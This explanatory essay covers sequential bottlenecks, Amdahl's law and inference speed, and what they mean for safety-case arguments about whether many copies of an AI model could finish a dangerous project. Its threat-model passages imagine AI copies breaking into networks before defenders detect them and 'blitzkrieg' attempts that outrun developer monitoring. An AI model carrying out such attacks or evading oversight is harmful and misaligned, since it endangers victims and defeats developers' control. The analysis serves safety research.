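# Faster AI inference and the argument that sequential steps limit dangerous AI

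## The argument that sequential steps limit what many AI copies can do

A sequential bottleneck is a part of a project whose steps must be done one after another, so adding workers cannot shorten it. In AI safety, sequential bottlenecks come up in arguments about what many copies of one AI model could do together. A company can run thousands of copies of its model at once. If a project such as breaking into a power company's network consisted entirely of independent tasks, a thousand copies could finish it about a hundred times faster than ten. But most projects have some steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. If enough of the work is like that, a thousand copies would finish only slightly sooner than ten.

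An intruder inside a company's network has to see what the first machine contains before choosing the second. A thousand intruders could read the first machine's files faster than one, but none of them could start on the second machine's files until someone had broken into it.

AI copies can sometimes avoid waiting for a step to finish by guessing its result. If a step has ten possible results, ten copies can each assume a different one and carry on from there. But the branches multiply, and covering every path through ten such steps takes ten billion copies. Guessing therefore works only when there are few branches or when one is much more likely than the rest.

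The economist Phil Trammell, of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a strong recent version of the argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). He discusses technological progress in general, and in particular what happens once AI systems do AI research. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. Trammell sees two separate obstacles in AI research. The first is that experiments have what he calls serial depth, meaning that some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening any single experiment takes a technological advance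 such as faster chips. The second obstacle is coordination, since a million AI researchers are only useful if they can avoid repeating each other's work and combine their results.

Trammell does not treat this as a fixed limit. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, would let engineers run tests in parallel that they now run one after another. He also expects copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their records without years of training. How far research can be split up is an empirical question that, he says, hardly anyone has studied.

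### Total output and the speed of one copy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model with its own stream of tokens. It ordinarily produces output tokens one after another, and its serial speed is the number it produces per second. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work-in-progress draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, converts 50 milliseconds per token into 20 tokens per second, or about 900 English words a minute.

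Total throughput is the combined output of all the copies. Like serial speed, it is measured in tokens per second, so figures for the two are easy to confuse. Gaikwad complains that software tools, benchmarks and academic papers use "tokens per second" inconsistently. NVIDIA's *Metrics* documentation has separate entries for tokens per second per system and tokens per second per user. The per-user figure includes the wait before the first token, which hardly matters when the output is long.

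Suppose a provider runs 100 copies of a model, each generating 50 tokens per second, for a total of 5,000 tokens per second. If the provider buys a second, identical set of machines and runs 200 copies, the total doubles to 10,000, but each copy still generates 50. A 90,000-token chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before therefore still takes half an hour.

Total throughput and the speed of each copy can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the provider buys no new hardware and runs 200 copies on the original machines, where each now generates only 40 tokens per second. Total throughput rises by 60%, to 8,000 tokens per second, but the same chain of reasoning takes seven and a half minutes longer. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. NVIDIA notes that total throughput rises with the number of simultaneous requests until the chips are saturated,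 while the speed for each user falls. SemiAnalysis' *Throughput*, a glossary entry from a chip research firm, gives the same warning.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers had this argument long before language models existed. In 1967 many of them thought that the single computer had reached its limits and that progress would come from connecting many computers together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disagreed. About 40% of the instructions in real production work were for what he called data management housekeeping, and that share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was highly unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. Housekeeping also appeared to be sequential, which alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing "is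 wasted" unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

His paper contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint pointed out. Later writers supplied the formula that now carries his name. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives it in a form equivalent to this one:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here N is the number of workers and s is the serial fraction, the share of the original duration that more workers cannot shorten. If one worker needs 1 unit of time, the serial part takes s however many workers there are. The rest takes 1 − s for one worker and (1 − s)/N for N workers who split it evenly. The new duration is the sum of the two parts, and the speedup is 1 divided by that sum. As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/s.

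A project that would take one copy of a model 100 days has 20 days of sequential work and 80 days of divisible work if s = 0.2, the share Amdahl reached by halving his 40%.

| Copies (N) | Duration in days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 28 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 4.81 |
| 1,000 | 20.08 | 4.98 |
| no limit | 20 | 5 |

The first nine extra copies save 72 days, and the next 990 save fewer than eight. With s = 0.5 the curve flattens even sooner: ten copies need 55 days and a thousand need about 50. With s = 0.01, ten copies need about 11 days and a thousand need about one, so it is false that a thousand would finish little sooner than ten. The strength of a bottleneck argument therefore depends heavily on s, which the formula doesn't provide.

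Gustafson objected instead that Amdahl's law assumes a problem of fixed size. Scientists with a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and the extra work is nearly all parallel. This explains how a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, had run three physics programs between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster than a single processor would have. The programs' serial fractions were between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson therefore proposed holding the running time constant and measuring how much more work gets done.

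That is a good objection for physics simulations, where extra computing power can go into a finer grid. It has less force against a bottleneck argument about a dangerous project, because the goal fixes the size of the job. Someone who wants to break into one particular network gains nothing from a larger version of the task. A thousand copies could still use the same weeks to explore more options and produce a better plan, which is a real advantage but not the same as finishing early.

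In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the law describes AI models. They gave teams of one to five copies of the same model a programming job made of twenty subtasks and timed how long each team took. In the highly parallel version, eighteen of the subtasks were independent of one another. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the highly serial version, sixteen depended on each other. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance so that the copies lost little time deciding who should do what, and they repeated each type of trial five times because providers' response times vary.

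Teams gained most on the parallel jobs, generally less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones, which is the order the law predicts. Even on the parallel jobs they fell short of the law's limit, which for five copies is about 3.6 times the speed of one. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, analyzed separately, did not fall significantly below the limit. Five copies on a coding exercise is a much smaller effort than a thousand copies on a months-long project, and the researchers built the dependencies into the tasks, so the experiment does not measure the serial fraction of a real cyberattack. It does support treating the law as an upper limit for teams of AI copies, with real teams sometimes well below it.

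### Inability arguments and deadlines

Bottleneck arguments matter for safety because developers may have to justify releasing a model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes how a developer could do so with a safety case, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. The paper sorts the arguments a safety case could use into four categories.

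- An inability argument is that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting. The robber is an infant who cannot walk yet.
- A control argument is that the system cannot cause the harm given the restrictions around it. The robber is in jail.
- A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause the harm even though it could. The robber is firmly committed to obeying the law.
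- A deference argument is that a credible AI adviser vouches for the system. The owner of the diamond takes the word of a security firm's manager.

An inability argument usually starts with a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker. The red team lists strategies by which the model, or somebody using it, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies either. The developer trains the model on these tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and checks that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the training would have revealed the ability, that the model will not acquire it during deployment, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers.

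Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to hold even for a model with substantial computing resources on servers that nobody monitors, which means it has to hold for a large number of copies. They also warn that a large collection of systems might pool insights to do something no single system could, such as develop a bioweapon. Testing thousands of systems together is difficult, so they suggest measuring how the quality of the systems' research changes as their number goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They do not discuss Amdahl's law, but it would appeal to a developer making an inability argument. Its ceiling of 1/s holds for any number of copies, so the developer would not need to know how many an attacker could run.

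But a speed limit alone shows only that the project takes a while. To show that the project is safe, the argument also needs a deadline. Many threats are dangerous only if the attacker finishes before somebody detects the attempt, repairs the weakness or intervenes. When Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk from an AI system acting on its own, they focus on the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches that attempt or any other, because the developer can respond to a failed attempt by withdrawing its systems.

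Cybersecurity has some measured deadlines. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that in the break-ins the security firm investigated in 2025, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. If the hundred-day project in the table were an intrusion of this kind, no number of copies could finish it in under 20 days, so the argument holds against a defender who notices after 14. With a longer deadline, the argument can fail. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw that attackers were already known to be exploiting, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, an article on Verizon's annual breach report. If the project needed such a flaw to stay open for its whole duration, one copy could not finish within 43 days, but ten could finish with time to spare. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports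 that the median intruder in long-term espionage cases stayed hidden for 122 days, which is long enough for a single copy. These figures are all medians, so the attacker had longer in about half of the cases.

The argument also depends on who sets the deadline. If only the developer's own monitoring would stop the model in time, the argument is a control argument, and it fails once somebody steals the model and runs it elsewhere. A deadline set by the victim's defences still applies after a theft.

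Some attacks avoid the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes because they do not divide the work. Clymer and colleagues describe a "blitzkrieg", in which many systems launch separate attempts at once so that at least one gets through before the developer can react. If a thousand copies each attempt the whole project, a typical attempt takes just as long, but the odds that at least one succeeds are higher, and the luckiest may finish well ahead of the average.

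Where an attacker does need to divide the work, the argument looks solid, because 20 days is longer than 14 and adding copies won't shorten it. But the 20 days is an estimate of how long one copy would take, and it assumes a certain serial speed. Amdahl's law has no term for that speed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design, lists what the law assumes: identical workers, growth by adding more of them, and a fixed split between serial and parallel work. These assumptions leave out workers that get faster, although Amdahl himself had pointed to sequential speed as the thing to improve. If the 20 days consist entirely of a model's own reasoning, a copy that runs twice as fast needs only 10 days, and the same attack fits within the 14.

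## Why faster copies and more copies have different effects

Most projects require a model to wait as well as reason. A model that designs a laboratory experiment has to wait for the result, and a model that writes a program has to wait while the program runs. Amdahl's serial fraction includes both this waiting and the reasoning that has to happen in order, because extra workers cannot shorten either. Faster copies shorten only the reasoning, so a calculation of the speedup they provide has to count the two separately.

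### Adding speed to Amdahl's law

Take a project that one copy would finish in 1 unit of time, and divide that time into shares that add up to 1:

- Sequential thinking, a, is reasoning in which each step needs the one before.
- Divisible thinking, b, is reasoning that copies can split among themselves.
- Outside waiting, c, is time that neither more copies nor faster copies can shorten, such as the growth of a cell culture.

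The speed multiple, k, is a copy's serial speed divided by the speed used to estimate how long the project would take. If the estimate is based on 50 tokens per second and a new service delivers 700, k is 14.

A copy that runs k times faster gets through the sequential thinking in a/k. The divisible thinking takes b/(kN), because N copies share it and each of them works k times faster. The waiting still takes c. Adding these up gives the new duration, and the speedup is 1 divided by it:

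speedup = 1 / (a/k + b/(kN) + c)

When k = 1, this is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of a + c. As N grows without limit, the middle term goes to zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(a/k + c). If k also grows without limit, the ceiling is 1/c.

Suppose a software project and a laboratory project would each take one copy 90 days, including 72 days of thinking that can be divided among copies. The remaining 18 days of the software project consist of 13.5 days of sequential thinking and 4.5 days of waiting (a = 0.15, c = 0.05). For the laboratory project, they consist of 4.5 days of sequential thinking and 13.5 days of waiting (a = 0.05, c = 0.15). Both projects have a serial fraction of 0.20, so by Amdahl's law, adding copies that run at the original speed can't finish either project in less than 18 days, a speedup of 5.

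| Copies and speed | Software project, days | Laboratory project, days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, k = 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 14 copies, k = 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 1 copy, k = 14 | 10.6 | 19.0 |
| unlimited copies, k = 1 | 18 | 18 |
| unlimited copies, k = 14 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| unlimited copies, unlimited speed | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Making the copies 14 times faster raises the software project's ceiling from 5 to about 16.5, but the laboratory project's only to about 6.5. With enough copies, the divisible thinking takes almost no time, and faster copies can remove at most a/(a + c) of the time that remains. That share is 75% for the software project and 25% for the laboratory project, so knowing that a fifth of a project is serial isn't enough to tell whether faster inference matters.

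The difference is clearest when there is a deadline. Suppose an attacker with unlimited copies has 14 days, which is Mandiant's median for how long an intruder goes undetected. The attacker can finish a project with the software project's shares in time if copies run about 1.4 times faster than assumed, but a project with the laboratory project's shares requires copies that run nine times faster. With a 10-day deadline, the software project requires copies that run about 2.5 times faster, and the laboratory project can't be finished in time at any speed.

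Fourteen copies at the old speed have the same total throughput as one copy that runs 14 times faster, but they need 23.1 days for either project. The fast copy finishes the software project in 10.6 days, sooner than any number of slow copies could. In the formula, one copy that is k times faster always does at least as well as k ordinary copies, because extra speed shortens all of the thinking, while extra copies shorten only the part that can be split among them.

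If anything, the formula overstates what extra copies achieve, because it leaves out the time they spend coordinating. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, discusses Amdahl's law alongside Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. A team of ten has 45 pairs of workers who might need to talk and a team of a thousand has 499,500, whereas speeding up one copy adds no pairs.

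The formula may understate the benefit of speed because it treats waiting time as fixed. A faster model could reason more in the same time about which experiment to run, and then need fewer experiments. The formula may also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that a faster copy reasons as well as a slow one and uses the same number of tokens.

### Serial depth

The formula also treats a, the amount of sequential thinking in a job, as fixed, although it depends partly on how the copies approach the job. If a thousand copies could each make a short attempt at a problem and then pick the best answer, divisible thinking would replace the long chain of sequential reasoning. A bottleneck argument would then be weaker than it looks, even if copies never got any faster.

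Whether this works depends on the problem's serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before. Depth is different from the total amount of work. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions, but the depth is only 20, because half a million workers could add the numbers in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds.

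*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to make the same distinction. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

To make this exact, they borrow a definition from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and whose depth grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Roughly, the number of workers may grow a lot as the problem gets bigger, but the number of rounds may grow only a little. Adding numbers easily meets this definition, and problems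 that don't meet it are inherently serial.

One likely example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each new cell from three cells in the row above. With one worker per cell, the workers can fill in a whole row at once. But nobody knows a general way to find the millionth row without working through the rows before it. Predicting how colliding particles move is difficult for the same reason, because a set of billiard balls can imitate any computer. Theorists call these problems P-complete, which means that a fast parallel method for one of them would yield one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

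A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it can only do a fixed number of sequential steps. It does more steps by generating its reasoning as text and processing that text in later passes. Its serial speed therefore determines how many sequential steps it can do in an hour. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that more parallel computation will not be enough for progress in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of physical systems, and that more serial computation will be needed. They ask hardware designers to work on making machines faster at sequential computation as well as more parallel.

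Some kinds of model add steps without adding much depth. Diffusion models, for example, start from noise and refine it over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass has a fixed depth, even an unlimited number of passes cannot solve an inherently serial problem. The proof assumes a well-trained model and does not cover outputs whose complexity grows with the problem, so it doesn't limit everything a diffusion model could do with a long text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that very different models do the same amount of sequential reasoning at the same token rate.

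Parallel work can always replace sequential steps, but the amount required usually grows exponentially, as it did for copies trying to guess ahead in a chain of ten-way choices. Liu and colleagues mention two situations that require less. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most of the cases people meet have a parallel solution, and an approximate answer may be easy to find in parallel when the exact one isn't. An attacker rarely needs the exact answer. Their results describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so they don't establish whether planning a particular break-in takes a hundred dependent steps or a million.

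### A task on which short attempts fail

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task for comparing long chains with short ones directly. The model reads a randomly ordered list of the connections in a network and has to work out which of two target points is connected to a starting point, so guessing is right half the time.

The first analysis uses a simplified reasoner that can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time. In a network of two separate paths, each L steps long, this reasoner can always find the answer with L − 1 lookups, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer it is right exactly half the time. Holding a vote among a million such short attempts does not help, because each one is no better than a random guess.

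A less extreme network is what the researchers call a bridge graph, in which every junction offers a short route and a longer one, and some versions add a dead end. A short attempt can succeed, but only with correct guesses at junction after junction. The researchers proved that the number of short attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions, even when each attempt is somewhat longer than the shortest route. When there are many junctions, a single attempt about a third longer than those succeeds almost every time. The proof applies to the simplified reasoner, and the claim that real transformers behave like it is heuristic.

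The experiments support it. The researchers trained small transformers on bridge graphs of increasing depth, some on examples showing only the shortest route and others on complete searches that included wrong turns. A walker choosing at random has a 1 in 48 chance of taking the shortest route all the way at depth three, and a 1 in 768 chance at depth five. Models trained on shortest routes did about as well as this random walker. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept any that contained a valid route, the success rate matched the chance that at least one of that many random walkers would succeed. Models trained on full searches solved the task with a single long chain of steps.

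Three larger open models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B, showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their general approach. Voting helped only beyond that point.

Mirtaheri and colleagues chose these networks because they expected long chains to win, so the result shows that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. They also found that once chains were long enough, adding more chains could become a more efficient way to improve results than lengthening them further, which had diminishing returns. So a task can have a minimum depth that chains must reach before extra copies can help much.

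### Comparisons at equal budgets

Researchers have got apparently contradictory results on more ordinary tasks. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models competition maths problems and graduate-level science questions. In one condition, a model produced three, six or nine independent answers and took a vote. In the other, it produced the same number one after another, each building on the last. Every answer could use up to 4,096 tokens, so the total budgets were equal. The sequential method did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and narrowly lost one. The largest gap was on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where Qwen3-235B got 76.7% right with six sequential answers and 30.0% with six independent ones.

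The cap of 4,096 tokens probably accounts for part of this. A competition problem can take more reasoning than that, and a model that builds on its earlier attempts can continue where it left off, while an independent attempt has to start again. If most attempts are too short to reach the answer, adding more of them makes little difference. Qwen3-235B's parallel scores on the 2024 problems fit this explanation, at 43.3% with three answers and 40.0% with six or nine. The gaps were much smaller on the science questions, where Kimi-K2, for example, gained at most 2.5 percentage points from working in sequence.

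Voting also falls short when a model has to carry out many steps in a row without losing track. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 12B on such tasks, either letting it reason before each turn or having it skip the reasoning and vote among enough samples to use the same number of tokens. Voting improved the results slightly, but far less than reasoning did. The researchers contrast this with maths and common-sense questions, where earlier work had found voting highly competitive.

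Other researchers have found that long reasoning can make answers worse. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), models that spent 16,000 tokens on parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than models that spent them on a single attempt, which the researchers prolonged by telling the model to wait and think more. The benchmarks were all maths, from school word problems to the AIME. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a similar experiment with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, a longer budget changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and on easier problems this began at smaller budgets.

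These experiments test what happens when a model is stopped before it finishes, which is different from giving it a problem that needs a long chain. A model that has already solved a school maths problem gains nothing from another 10,000 tokens, and it may abandon the right answer. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, among several answers to the same question, the shortest was more accurate than the longest by up to 34.5%. But a model may write a long answer because it is struggling with the question, in which case stopping it earlier would not have produced the right answer.

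Some results favour parallel attempts even when models aren't forced to prolong their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that models which skipped their long reasoning were more accurate for a given token budget. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues found that voting and self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own answer, both made better use of computation than simply allowing more thinking. Self-reflection is sequential, so their result counts against longer thinking but not against sequential steps in general.

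### When copies can replace depth

Differences in how often a single attempt succeeds explain much of the disagreement. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.3, ten copies find a right answer 97% of the time. With p = 0.001, ten copies find one about 1% of the time, and reaching 95% takes around 3,000 copies. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) summarises the experimental record: once parallel sampling has dealt with the problems a model can already solve fairly often, each further problem tends to need exponentially more computation, and progress stalls. Problems with many dependent steps tend to have a small p, because an error at any step can ruin the attempt.

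Copies of one model are not really independent either. Trammell points out that their biases are highly correlated and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If all the copies share a blind spot, the formula above is too optimistic.

Finding a right answer helps only if somebody can recognise it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested this with five inexpensive models on 350 tasks. On programming problems, each model wrote two programs and submitted the one that passed more of the problem's example tests. Across 500 model-problem pairs, this turned 31 failures into successes and no successes into failures. When each model instead wrote three programs and judged them itself, average accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. GLM-5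 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of 100 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, mostly because the judging step failed to return a choice. When the example tests replaced the judge, it submitted a correct program for 87.

On the maths problems, generating three answers and then judging them raised average accuracy by 4.0 points. Revising a single answer, which only two of the models had room to do, raised it by 0.8 points but used much less compute. Parallel attempts did well here, but they were compared with a single round of criticism and correction, not with a long chain of sequential steps.

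Yang and colleagues also tested workflows in which a model acts through apps. A model can't discard a bad attempt in these workflows because its actions have already changed something, so the researchers had the models compare several plans and carry out one. Average accuracy fell by more than four points. This is weak evidence against comparing plans, because two of the models mostly failed to produce usable plans or choices. The sequential method, in which a model reviewed its progress every two steps, also made results worse.

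An attacker's project would probably include both work that can be divided among copies and work that depends more on sequential reasoning. Copies searching for a flaw in a program on the attacker's own machine can fail thousands of times without consequences, and a test shows when one succeeds, so the search can be divided even if each attempt is long. Inside a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defender and may be impossible to undo, so more copies are much less of a substitute for careful sequential reasoning.

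### Equal tokens and equal time

Most of these comparisons hold the number of tokens constant, which is the right way to compare how much computation an answer takes. Under a deadline, elapsed time matters too, and token counts don't measure it because parallel tokens are generated at the same time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes both comparisons on a set of 500 maths problems. To reach about 83% accuracy, the model s1.1-32B needed about a ninth as many tokens with one long chain as with parallel voting, but parallel voting reached that accuracy 1.6 times sooner.

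A lightly loaded chip can run several streams in almost the same time as one. The model generated only 22.7 tokens per second in a single stream. Increasing the number of streams from one to 16 added nearly ten points of accuracy and took almost no extra time, but going from 16 to 64 added little more accuracy and made each step take longer.

The advantage varied with the model. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, reached 80.1% accuracy in 30 seconds with parallel attempts, and took about 1.4 times as long to reach the same accuracy with a single chain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not built for long reasoning, a longer chain barely helped and parallel attempts stayed ahead. The researchers also made QwQ-32B's single stream up to 1.64 times faster, which raised its accuracy within a fixed time by as much as 7.5%. They concluded that for models that benefit most from long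 chains, speeding up the stream should come before adding more streams.

These results slightly weaken bottleneck arguments even if serial speed stays constant. Suppose parallel attempts could shorten all the sequential thinking in the software project by the same factor of 1.6. That thinking would take about 8.4 days instead of 13.5, and the whole project about 12.9 days instead of 18, which would meet a 14-day deadline. Nobody has shown that a result from maths questions answered within minutes carries over to a project lasting months, and a longer project may well contain more steps that have to wait for earlier ones. But a developer who measures a from how one copy happens to work will get a higher figure than a clever attacker would.

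Parallel attempts at the sequential part also save little time compared with a large increase in speed. With copies 14 times faster and no such attempts, the same project takes 5.5 days. Adding parallel attempts reduces that to 5.1 days.

### How far research can be divided

Trammell wrote about the limits of parallel research in response to a standard argument about automated AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this argument. If AI systems take over the development of AI, better systems produce still better ones, and the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Models of this process usually assume that research can absorb any number of researchers. In these models, doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of progress, but adding enough of them can make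 progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows people or AI systems to divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. The research effort that counts is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. In the past, he thinks, researchers were usually scarcer. That could change if automation makes them abundant. What happens next depends on how quickly the parallelization technology improves:

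- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limit never matters and the standard argument goes through.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later and more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

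Trammell thinks automated research would probably still lead to a technological explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence doesn't show when it would happen.

He rejects the idea that enough chips would let a laboratory try everything at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Experiments have to build on earlier results, and only faster chips let a laboratory finish a series of them sooner, while more chips let it run more series at the same time. The distinction between N and k therefore applies to experiments as well as researchers.

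In AI research, some of the waiting on outside processes is for training code to run. Unlike the time a cell culture takes to grow, that wait would be shorter with faster training hardware, but a better method of generating text would not reduce it. Two improvements that raise a copy's serial speed by the same amount could therefore affect AI research quite differently, depending on whether they also speed up the experiments.

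### How much to discount parallel labour

AI forecasters argue on internet forums about how many slow researchers one fast researcher is worth. One exchange concerned AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research that year. In the scenario's October 2027, 330,000 copies of an AI system think at 57 times human speed. If each copy's work counts in full, they do about 1.6 million person-years of research that month.

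One of the participants replied that the figure depends on the penalty for parallel labour. The copies think 57 times faster than a team of 100 human researchers, and there are 3,300 times as many of them. With no penalty, the larger number would be worth a further 3,300-fold speedup of the team, and the month would contain about 15,700 years of the team's work. If the larger number is worth only a further 50-fold speedup, the month would contain about 240 years. Both estimates count the speed of 57 in full, so the 66-fold difference between them comes entirely from how they treat the number of copies.

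The heavier penalty is close to taking a square root, since the square root of 3,300 is about 57. Even this penalty limits large numbers of copies less than Amdahl's law does, because a hundred times as many copies always achieve ten times as much, whereas under Amdahl's law they eventually achieve almost nothing more.

Those who heavily discount extra copies argue that new ideas build on old ones. A researcher who tests each idea before thinking of the next learns from every test, while a crowd that thinks of all its ideas beforehand learns only once. One forum author therefore expects faster copies to matter far more than extra copies, but limits the claim to fields such as pure mathematics and software, where a test takes less than a second and costs less than a cent. In other fields, the tests become the bottleneck. In the AI 2027 exchange, the participant who calculated the 240 years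 added that the researchers would still have only one month's worth of computing power for their experiments.

Trammell proposes measuring the penalty by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and seeing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Running a smaller group at a higher serial speed, with the same total number of tokens, would then show how many extra copies it takes to match a faster one.

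## What limits how fast one copy can generate text

Whether running fewer copies of a model can make each one faster depends on the hardware. On any given set of chips, each token takes a minimum amount of time, most of it spent moving data rather than calculating.

### One decoding step

A model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which engineers call prefill. Then it decodes, generating output tokens one at a time. Decoding takes most of the time when the output is long, and each step of it works like this:

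1. The chips start from the latest token, which the model represents as a long list of numbers.
2. They read the first layer's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, from memory. They also read the stored context, or KV cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the chips don't have to compute them again.
3. They do the layer's arithmetic. If several chips share the layer, each of them has only part of the result, so they exchange parts before going on.
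4. They do the same for every other layer in order. No layer can start until the one before it has finished.
5. The last layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* why reading memory usually takes longest. When a model generates a single stream, the chips use each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token. If a weight takes up two bytes (16 bits), that is one operation per byte. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Prefill doesn't have this problem because the chips use each weight for all of the prompt's tokens at once.

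### A simple bound

If the chips have to read all the weights for every token, a copy cannot run faster than this:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data from memory to its processors. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so the bound is about 24 tokens per second. Engineers can also store each parameter in fewer bits, a technique called quantization, which may cost some accuracy. At 4 bits the weights shrink to 35 GB and the bound rises to about 96 tokens per second. (The 16-bit version doesn't actually fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory. Two chips can hold half of it each and read their halves at the same time, which doubles the bound to 48.)

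Good software comes close to this bound. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) describes a program that ran Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on a consumer graphics card. The program took 15.4 milliseconds per token, or about 65 tokens per second, around 90% of the theoretical maximum. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 nearly halved the time, to 7.8 milliseconds.

Other software falls well short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia's L4, a smaller chip, where a model took 62.3 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. A 4-bit version should take about a quarter as long. One common 4-bit method took 59.4 milliseconds and another took 45.2, while a third, with code tuned for that generation of chip, took 17.4. Switching from the slowest of these methods to the fastest would therefore make the model more than three times faster on the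 same chip.

The bound also falls as a copy generates text, because the stored context grows with every token. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 GB of stored context after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB after 128,000. With 4-bit weights, the chip has to read about 36 GB per token at the shorter length and about 78 GB at the longer one, where the bound drops to 43 tokens per second. Long chains of sequential reasoning are therefore slower per token than short ones, unless the model's design keeps the stored context small. A newer design from DeepSeek shrinks it roughly tenfold.

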